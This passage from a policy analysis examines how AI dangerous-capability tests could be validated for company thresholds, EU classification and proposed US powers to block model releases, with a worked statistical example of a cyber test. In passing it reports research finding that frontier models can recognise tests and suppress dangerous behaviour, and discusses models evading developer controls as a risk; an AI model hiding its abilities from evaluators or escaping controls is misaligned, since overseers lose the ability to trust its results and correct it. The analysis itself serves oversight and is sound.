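or 7.5 percentage points. The AI group's true completion rate could therefore have been about 6 points higher than the other group's, which would nearly double it.

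OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, while the trial was under way, and rated it High for biology. The company was being cautious, and the trial did not test whether the rating was right, so the trial does not show that the rating was a mistake. Together, the rating and the trial suggest that a model can reach a threshold on a company's tests before it gives novices much measurable help in the laboratory.

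Epoch AI, a research group, examined the companies' biology tests in June 2025 and found a related weakness. Many were question sets that measured knowledge better than hands-on skill, and models already scored close to the maximum on them. Companies have since added harder tests, including the exercises with expert teams, but these mostly end in a written plan or a simulation.

The laboratory result is also more than a year old. Models are now much stronger, and users have had time to get better at working with them. Repeating the trial with a 2026 model would be one of the most useful steps toward qualification, because a second data point would begin to show whether higher benchmark scores go with more success in the lab.

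Records of actual misuse might eventually help too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. A blocked attempt does not show how much the model would have helped them. The users were also scientists, whereas the lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with only basic training.

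Better reporting would make the existing tests easier to judge. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under STREAM, companies would report details such as how they elicited the model's best performance, how human experts did on the same tasks, and how the results led to the conclusion. A company that followed the standard closely would have to address Mowshowitz's question about which results would have changed the decision.

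### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside testers mostly had only brief access to a model before its release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the capabilities of Opus 5.5, under an unpaid agreement. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text. METR states that it did not aim to verify whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

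In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

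Embedded assessors could answer questions that a system card leaves open, such as whether staff disagreed about CB-2 or set a cut-off before seeing the results. The comparison with bank examiners holds only in part, because an examiner works for a public authority with legal powers and the bank cannot end the arrangement. METR and the others are there because the companies invited them, and neither company has promised to follow their advice.

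Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and its policy also provides for outside reviews of them. A review is required when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. A separate check, roughly once a year, covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, much like the audit in Illinois.

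### When a company's decision becomes regulatory

On its own, a threshold decision is private. The company writes the rule, applies it and can change it, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and says it cannot commit unilaterally to the safety measures it recommends for the whole industry.

This changes when a law attaches consequences to the company's own rule, as the state laws do and the European code does less directly. The company still decides, but a regulator or an attorney general can then ask whether it followed its rule, and a bad test becomes a legal risk for the company.

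Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while the company addresses legal definitions, such as those in SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks. Some of its commitments may therefore appear only in the voluntary policy. Before qualifying a test for a company's threshold, an authority would need to check that the threshold is in a legally enforceable document.

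Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But it thinks nobody can yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers flexible arguments for now. This reasoning is persuasive for CB-2, where even the definition changed this year, but weaker for the lower thresholds, which companies have been testing against since at least 2025.

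### A context of use for smaller models, and the six conditions

At the frontier, the lower biological threshold no longer separates one model from another, since companies already apply the safeguards to their flagship models. It is still a live question for smaller and cheaper models, where unnecessary blocking is a nuisance and missing safeguards could be dangerous. A statement for that decision might read:

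> A developer may rely on scores from the current edition of a named set of virology troubleshooting tasks when deciding whether a model needs the safeguards tied to the developer's lower biological threshold. This use covers only models less capable overall than the developer's flagship. Testers run the tasks on a version without safeguards, with stated tools and attempts, and count refusals as successes. If the model scores at least a stated margin below a reference model that gave novices no material help in a laboratory trial, the result supports a finding that the model is below the threshold. A higher score means only that the developer needs more evidence.

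This uses the laboratory trial as a reference point, so nobody has to run a new trial for every small model. The models Hong and colleagues tested are the obvious first candidates, but the trial's margin of error is too wide. Cutting it from 7.5 points to 3 would take roughly 950 novices, about six times as many as in the original trial. Measuring an outcome that more novices reach, such as growing cells, would cost less, provided experts agree that it is informative about the whole process. Google would probably also need a lower cut-off because it has an extra level for less severe harm.

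Anthropic and OpenAI say who makes the decision, and Google could easily do the same. As with release advice, the test becomes more valuable if a public body, here the AI Office or a state attorney general, also agrees to accept it.

A model below the threshold can be released without the extra classifiers and access controls. Failing to identify a dangerous model is much worse than blocking some harmless biology requests, so the margin should be generous. A low score could be almost enough to justify releasing a small model without these safeguards, but it would not change the decision for a flagship model.

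Developers would use a qualified evaluation many times. Anthropic alone released major models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November 2026, and most developers also sell smaller versions. All three companies could use the same tasks even though their thresholds differ.

The reference standard for this threshold is better than for most dangerous capabilities, but it depends on one trial with 2025 models and users. If people have become more skilled at using AI, a model that gave novices no material help then might give them some now, so the anchor would need retesting every year or two.

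A company could revise its thresholds easily, perhaps too easily. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated research. A company should be free to correct a bad threshold, but if it changes one while a model is in testing, it should publish the result under both the old and new wording.

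## Proposed powers to block a model's release

No American official has a power over AI models comparable to the FDA's power over new drugs, which companies cannot sell until the agency approves them. Developers decide whether to release a model that has reached one of their own thresholds, and Executive Order 14409 creates no mandatory licence. Several proposals would let the government block a model's release, and each would need some way to establish that the model was dangerous enough to justify blocking it.

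The government came closest to a block in June, with the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the order restricted access only for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented and reports doubts about whether the law lets the government dictate who may use an AI system.

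### Four proposals

Only one of the four main proposals, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is a bill before Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the bill went to two House committees. It apparently had not left them by early December.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a "duty of care" for developers and a power to block unsafe models. They had published no text by September, when Stan (2026) summarised a Reuters report on the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Semafor's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session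 after the November election, and no agreed bill seems to have appeared since.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Nobody appears to have introduced it. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point framework on 7 October, but it contains no legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

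| | FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers, and the Commerce Department for its own finding | In dispute | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government and third parties |
| What justifies a block | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A judgement that the model is unsafe, with no agreed standard | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No blocking power specified |
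| Who must prove it | The Secretary of Commerce | Undecided | The Commerce Department | Not specified |
| What appeal there is | An expedited hearing, then the federal courts | A challenge in federal court | A judge decides before any block | Not specified |

Under Anthropic's draft, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. The department would therefore have no authority to qualify a test. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company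 would revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day. A separate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The senators asked for a vote in September, but *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against burdensome rules and President Trump dismissed fears of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Given that opposition, none of these proposals looks close to becoming law.

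Australia's proposal would give the government less power. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) reports that frontier companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Parliament has not passed the legislation. Mills describes no power to refuse a release and no specified test methods. A government could learn a great deal about a model from such requirements, but there is little reason to qualify a test unless a bad result has a consequence.

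### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk is close to the one in the three state laws, but adds help with cyber weapons.

The process could start with a private verifier. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one, and the verifier would report at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

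To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intended to use, and the department would have to find every element adequate. If technology made the methods obsolete, the department would have to revoke the licence. This resembles qualification, except that the approval applies to one verifier's plan, so a second verifier using the same test would have to get it approved again.

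The Secretary could act before completing a full assessment. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Section 8(b)(2) is the natural place for a qualified test. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, the department must apply them in a technical assessment before the Secretary makes the finding, and attach the assessment to it. The clause does not require the Secretary to publish any methods or to reach the conclusion that the assessment supports. But if the Secretary issued an order despite a reassuring result, the attached assessment would give the developer evidence against it. The timing also looks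 workable, because the European code treats 20 business days, about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, and a provisional order lasts 45 days.

Each order must also state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A test score could be one of those conditions. Orders can apply to certain users or uses, or depend on whether the developer has put particular safeguards in place. The Secretary could, for example, leave the protected version of a model on sale and suspend a version with fewer safeguards.

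The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing. The developer could then challenge it in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not use export controls for that reason.

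### What each legal standard asks of a test

A test can show that a model is able to carry out an attack, but not that a catastrophe is imminent in the ordinary sense of being about to happen. For a catastrophe to follow, somebody has to attempt the attack (or the model has to attempt it unprompted), the safeguards have to fail, and the damage has to be enormous. Evidence for those steps would have to come from elsewhere, such as intelligence about a group trying to use the model, or logs of the model escaping its developer's controls.

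The FRONTIER Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" more broadly than the phrase suggests, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this covers a present risk of a disaster that may be far off. A model that gives novices weapons help they could not get elsewhere arguably poses a present risk from the day of its release. On that reading, a capability score could provide much of the support the Secretary needs for a finding. A developer would reply that every existing risk is "present", so this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, and a court might well agree. Congress could avoid the dispute by defining how soon or how likely the harm must be.

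The duty of care in the Senate talks concerns the developer's conduct. Companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, says the Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The burden of proof would then fall at least partly on the developer. A company could meet the duty despite an alarming score if it responded with strong safeguards, and could breach it by choosing a weak test, even if the score was low. A qualified test would mainly be evidence of which test a careful developer should have run.

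An evaluation score is most useful when a rule takes effect because a model has a certain capability. Executive Order 14409 designates covered models this way, though designation does not block their release. Cantwell's framework similarly calls for heightened review of systems that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" or could improve themselves in ways that bypass safety controls. NIST would set the standards, and a committee aide suggested that national security experts could test for weapons risks and third parties could test for deception or escape. A test could determine which models get the extra review without proof that any of them is about to cause harm.

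### A qualified test in court

A developer whose release was blocked would almost certainly challenge the decision in court, so the value of a qualified test depends on how a judge would treat its result. The judge could treat the result as conclusive, as creating a presumption that the developer may rebut, or as one piece of expert evidence.

Treating it as conclusive would be risky when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that one new model in 50 has some dangerous capability, and that a test detects it 95% of the time but also flags 5% of the models without it. The probability that a flagged model really has the capability is

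$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28.$$

More than two-thirds of the flagged models would not have the capability. The false-alarm rate would have to be below about 2% for a flagged model to be more likely than not to have it. Repeating the test would reduce random errors but would not correct a flaw in the tasks.

Once the evaluation's false-alarm rate was low enough, it would be defensible for a court to presume that a model scoring above the line had the capability unless the developer showed otherwise. The Secretary would still have to prove that the risk was imminent and large. Congress would probably have to write this presumption into law. European harmonised standards offer a precedent, although the presumption there favours companies rather than the government.

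Without a presumption, the result would count as expert evidence, and qualification could still help. Federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence partly by criteria from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. These include whether anyone has tested the method, its known error rate, and how widely experts accept it. A good qualification file would include evidence on all three. A judge reviewing an agency's decision usually asks whether the agency acted reasonably on the evidence, so having followed a published and validated method would also help the Secretary.

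Anthropic's draft would give the government much less help. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. An independent judge is a reasonable safeguard against a government that blocks models on weak grounds, but the judge should weigh the harm from refusing a block as well as the harm from ordering one.

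Secret tasks could also cause problems in court, because a developer will want its own experts to examine the test. The judge could allow that under strict confidentiality, and the department could then replace any tasks the experts had seen.

### The case for tying a block to tests, and the objections

The June order is a good reason to agree on tests beforehand. In R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer argue that arbitrary and unexplained use of export powers will make companies hold back new models. They are critics of government intervention and may oppose any blocking power, but published tests would address much of their complaint, because developers could find out before a release whether a model was likely to be blocked. The public would also benefit, because any official who ignored a bad result would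 have to do so on the record.

Tests may be too immature to be relied on this heavily. Mills cites research from OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic which found that frontier models can recognise a test and suppress dangerous behaviour during it. This is a serious problem for low scores but matters less for high ones, because a model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so, even if it is hiding other abilities. A high score therefore supports imposing a block better than a low score supports refusing or lifting one. Many of the tests' other weaknesses, such as small samples and unrealistic tasks, affect high scores too.

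Another reason to start narrowly is that the tests are immature. Cyber tests could support an order sooner than tests for manipulation. In the meantime, a Secretary would still have to act in an emergency, even without a good test. If every block required a validated test, the government could not block a model that posed a new danger nobody had yet learned to measure, so the FRONTIER Act is right to require published methods only where they exist.

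Critics also argue that safety rules favour large firms, which can afford to comply. Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner calls such efforts a significant barrier to entry. Neither criticism is specifically about tests, but the concern applies to them because a thorough evaluation needs specialists, computing power and weeks of work.

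The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring only the largest companies to hire a verifier. However, the Secretary could issue an emergency order against any developer of a frontier model. A young company might then face a block without any earlier test results to use in its defense. A qualified test that smaller developers could use for free would help them, provided the largest companies did not write it around their own models.

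Some critics think the power would be too weak. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. Independent verifiers might also be weak, especially under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Fixing the tasks, the attempts and the scoring would make it harder for auditors to compete by being lenient.

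### A context of use for an emergency order, and the six conditions

The FRONTIER Act is the most concrete proposal, and cyberattacks are the danger with the best available tests. A statement might read:

> The Secretary of Commerce may rely on scores from the current edition of a named set of network-attack tasks when deciding whether to issue, renew or rescind a final emergency order under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Testers run the tasks first on the model as its developer releases or uses it, and then on the model without safeguards. Both runs use stated tools, time and numbers of attempts. A score above a stated level in the first run supports a finding that the model can carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. It does not show that an attack is likely or that the damage would exceed the legal threshold. A low score supports rescinding an order only if testers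 have also looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities.

The first run matters because the bill requires the department to apply its methods to the developer's actual release or internal use. The second shows how much the result depends on the safeguards, and this would help the Secretary decide whether to suspend the whole model or only its less protected versions.

The Secretary clearly makes the decision and does not need the agreement of the under secretary who would oversee the verifiers. The promise to accept the test would be easy to keep within one department, but it would not bind a court.

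This decision has the heaviest consequences of those considered so far. A mistaken provisional order followed by a mistaken final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. Developers replace their models so quickly that a blocked model could be obsolete by the time its developer won a challenge. If the Secretary wrongly left a dangerous model available, people could die. A test with a high rate of either error would be hard to justify, and no single cut-off can make both rates low unless the test separates dangerous models from harmless ones very well.

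An evaluation score could support an order blocking a model's release but could not justify one on its own, because the finding behind the order also depends on how likely and how large the harm is. A score could come closer to deciding whether the order is rescinded if the order named that score as a condition for rescinding it.

Orders should be rare, but verifiers could include the same test in their six-monthly reports, and developers could run it before each release to see how close the model is to the threshold for an order. Those uses would also reveal the test's weaknesses before anyone had to defend it in court.

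As with other cyber tests, the performance of security professionals is a decent reference standard for the capability. No similar standard exists for imminence, or for whether an attack would cause a billion dollars of damage. Experts could use past attacks to estimate the damage, but a judge should hear that estimate separately from the test result.

The bill requires public consultation before the department makes regulations but does not clearly require it for published methods, so the Secretary could probably update the test's tasks fairly quickly. An order should name the edition of the test that supports it. If a later edition is harder or easier, the department would need to convert the old cut-off to the new scale. Otherwise, a change in the tasks alone could free a blocked model or keep it blocked.

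## One cyber test in four decisions: a worked example

The same cyber test could be reliable enough to justify making a company add safeguards but far too uncertain to justify keeping a model off the market. The hypothetical test in this example has 200 tasks, such as finding a software flaw, exploiting it, or moving through a network. The model gets a fixed set of tools and one attempt at each task. The cut-off is 60%, or 120 tasks.

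### Four contexts of use

- *Classifying a model.* The European Commission may rely on the score as evidence that a general-purpose model has advanced cyber capabilities. Testers switch the safeguards off. A score of 60% or more supports designation, alongside the other legal criteria.
- *Triggering a company safeguard.* A developer may rely on the score when deciding whether a model needs the protections tied to the developer's own cyber threshold. Testers switch the safeguards off. Only a score of 54% or less supports leaving the protections out.
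- *Advising before release.* A government institute may use the score when advising a developer on whether a model needs more work. Testers run the model with and without safeguards and report both scores with their margins of error. Neither score is a pass.
- *Refusing release.* The Secretary of Commerce, under a law like the proposed FRONTIER Act, may rely on the score as evidence of capability. Testers run the version that the developer plans to release. Only a score of 66% or more supports a block, and the Secretary needs separate evidence that serious harm is likely.

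Suppose a model scores 62% with or without its safeguards. The result supports designation, and the company has to add its protections. The institute passes the score on with a warning about its precision. The Secretary can't use the score to support a block.

### What a score of 62% means

The usual way to work out the precision of a score is to treat the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The model's true rate is the share of the whole pool that it would solve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap between the score and the true rate. For 62% on 200 tasks it is

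$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

or 3.4 percentage points. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before the test every true rate seemed equally likely. The plausible true rates then form a bell curve around 62%, and about 28% of the curve lies below the cut-off. So there is a 28% chance that the model belongs on the other side of the line.

This chance depends on the flat prior. If earlier models had true rates averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, a score of 62% would look partly like luck, and the chance would rise to about 41%.

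The cut-offs of 54% and 66% come from applying the same formula to a true rate of 60%, with the one-in-twenty chance of error used for the EU biology test.

All of this assumes the tasks are independent. If ten tasks rely on the same kind of software flaw, a model that can exploit it will solve all ten, and testers learn little more than they would from one task. Miller measured this effect on three language benchmarks with related questions and found that the correct standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times the simple ones. At the middle figure of 1.9, the 28% becomes 38%, and the Secretary would need a score of about 71% instead of 66%.

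The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions, adds uncertainty that extra tasks won't remove. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of rankings from benchmarks that use scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means that a ranking reflects only real differences. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised those scores by at most about 0.10. Because a classification applies to the model, which customers will connect to other tools, testers should run it with several scaffolds. A company that sells a model inside one fixed product can test that product instead.

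A low limit on computation can also hide a model's ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the AI Security Institute for ten models on 71 cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. If testers stop much earlier, 62% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. This is most worrying for the safeguard decision, which depends on trusting low scores.

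Scores also depend on chance and on how the instructions are worded. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, across 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Our model could easily have scored 60% or 64% on another run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rephrased instructions without changing their meaning and found that many models did worse.

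An AI judge would add another source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that simple standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications that used AI judges. Cyber tasks can mostly avoid this error because a program can check whether the attack worked.

### Two questions behind one score

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for separating some of these uncertainties. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the specific tasks in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all similar tasks. The two need different margins of error.

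For our test the difference is large. Suppose testers run all 200 tasks six times, the average is again 62%, and, as in one of Miller's examples, two-thirds of the variance in a single run comes from luck within each task and one-third from the choice of tasks. The chance that the model's true rate is below 60% is then about 4% for these 200 tasks but still about 19% for the wider pool, because repeating the same tasks gives no information about the tasks left out.

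The relevant figure depends on the decision. If a company has promised to add safeguards to any model that solves 60% of a named set of tasks, benchmark accuracy determines whether the promise applies. The other three decisions concern what a model could do to real networks, so they require at least generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which are closely related to the method CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When they tried the approach on 22 models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins than simple averages, though it requires more assumptions. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in averages. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two sets of reasoning tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent when given the same question repeatedly on one set, but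 their answers varied more on the other.

That difference could change a safety decision. Imagine that one model always solves the same 124 of our 200 tasks, while another has a 62% chance on every task. Both score about 62%. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate, which gives the first model a perfect 1 and the second only 0.06. Given five independent attempts at each task, the first still solves 62%, but the second solves

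$$1 - 0.38^5 \approx 99\%.$$

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how results vary on each task. Its focus is mainly on customers, who need consistent results, but an erratic model may be more useful to an attacker who can try again. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) therefore sets the danger threshold in its cyber example at success in just 10% of attempts. Our 60% cut-off would need a similar argument about what attackers can do with repeated tries.

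The Princeton researchers also want reports to cover the worst failures as well as the average. For a cyber test, that could mean listing the most damaging tasks the model solved, since 100 successes that include taking over a power company's network are more alarming than 124 easy ones.

### A test that is right 90% of the time

So far the question has been whether the model's true rate is above 60%. A decision-maker also needs to know whether models above 60% are dangerous. Suppose the test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of safe ones (its specificity), and an authority applies it to 50 models. The table shows the average results if ten are dangerous and if only one is.

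| | Ten dangerous models | One dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 9 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 4 | 4.9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 16% |
| Share of cleared models that are safe | 97% | 99.8% |

The test's positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct. As in the court example above, it falls when dangerous models are rare, here from 69% to 16%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared models that are safe. The 99.8% figure is high mainly because 98% of the models in that column were safe to begin with.

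A second test with different tasks would help. If it is as accurate as the first, its errors are independent of the first test's, and the authority acts only when both tests flag a model, the 16% rises to about 62%. However, the pair would catch only 81% of dangerous models. Requiring both flags would therefore suit a refusal much better than a safeguard, where letting more dangerous models through defeats the purpose.

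The 90% is also an average over whichever models the authority happens to test. By the simple formula, if random error were the only error, a model with a true rate of 65% would score above the cut-off about 93% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 61% would do so only about 61% of the time. If developers start aiming just below the cut-off, the test will become less accurate even if the tasks stay the same.

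### What the mistakes cost

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Extra legal duties for the provider | A capable model escapes those duties | Yes, but a reassessment takes months |
| Company safeguard | Blocks on legitimate security work | Attackers get a capable model with weak protection | The company can remove a block quickly, but can't undo an attack |
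| Release advice | Unnecessary repairs or a short delay | The developer releases the model with false confidence | Usually, until the release |
| Refusal | Lost sales and lost benefits to users | A dangerous model reaches the public | The authority can lift a block, but nobody can recall published weights |

The table of flags shows how bad a miss must be, relative to a false alarm, for acting on a flag to be worthwhile. If 16% of flags are correct, each dangerous model caught comes with about 5.4 false alarms, so a miss must be more than 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If 69% are correct, a miss need only be more than about 0.44 times as bad.

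For a company safeguard, even the harsher figure seems acceptable. Blocking some harmless requests on five models is annoying, but a serious attack could easily do more than five times as much harm. Mistaken advice does even less harm, provided that the institute tells the developer how often its warnings turn out to be wrong. Classification falls somewhere in between, because the duties are expensive but don't stop anyone from using the model.

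Wrongly refusing a model and wrongly allowing one both have serious consequences. A wrongful refusal can mean losing better cyber defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in protecting government networks. If five such models stay off the market for each dangerous one, hospitals and agencies may be left with weaknesses that those models would have found. Preventing a large enough catastrophe would still outweigh that loss, if the Secretary had separate evidence that the catastrophe was likely.

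People will also disagree about which errors are worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that, with the thresholds that trigger audits, some parties will tolerate unnecessary scrutiny and others will more readily tolerate gaps. The qualifying authority can publish the error rates, but whoever makes the decision has to weigh them.

### Where the 90% could come from

To measure sensitivity, testers need models they already know are dangerous. If the test flagged 18 of 20 such models, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points either side would take about 138 dangerous models, plus about as many safe ones to measure specificity. There aren't nearly enough frontier models for that.

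It is also unclear who could label them. Researchers can check the test only against a surrogate for real harm, such as the questions on making a pathogen that Google DeepMind describes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and every surrogate makes mistakes of its own. If our test and the reference are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only

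$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of models. If they share the same blind spots, they will agree more often and the test will look better than it is. Checking one set of hacking puzzles against another has exactly this problem.

The simplest comparison is with **human experts**. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found that two leading models could succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. This evidence suits classification, which is mostly about capability, but it goes out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that, within three months, the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7.

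Experts are much less useful for estimating harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to create malware successfully, given the hardest task its AI model could solve. From a baseline of 25% without AI, the estimates rose to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks, and the experts disagreed widely. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They found that disagreement grew with task difficulty, and advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

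**Controlled trials** measure how much a model helps people, which a company needs to know before it leaves out a safeguard. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which half of the 157 participants had access to 2025 models. Most differences between the groups in completing whole attacks were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, so the trial is weaker evidence of how much a model without safeguards would help.

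A qualifying authority might have labelled those models safe on this evidence. But *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models working as agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the results meant that a reference result from January was out of date by April.

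Testing the agent alone can also understate the risk. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people each spent eight hours attacking a practice network, half of them with an AI agent. Those with the agent made more valid findings and got into more machines. The same agent working alone never gained a foothold on an internal machine. A test like ours, with no human helper, could therefore clear a model that makes skilled attackers considerably more effective. The context of use should specify which attackers it covers, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that company thresholds often leave this out.

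For a refusal, the best reference available before release may be a realistic network with people defending it. Sperisen and colleagues recommend such exercises because passive targets have become too easy, though they admit live defenders make them much more complex and expensive. An authority could run a few of these exercises and check whether our 200 tasks predict the results. If they do, it could claim, for example, that the test was right 90% of the time about break-ins on defended networks, a more modest claim than being right about catastrophes.

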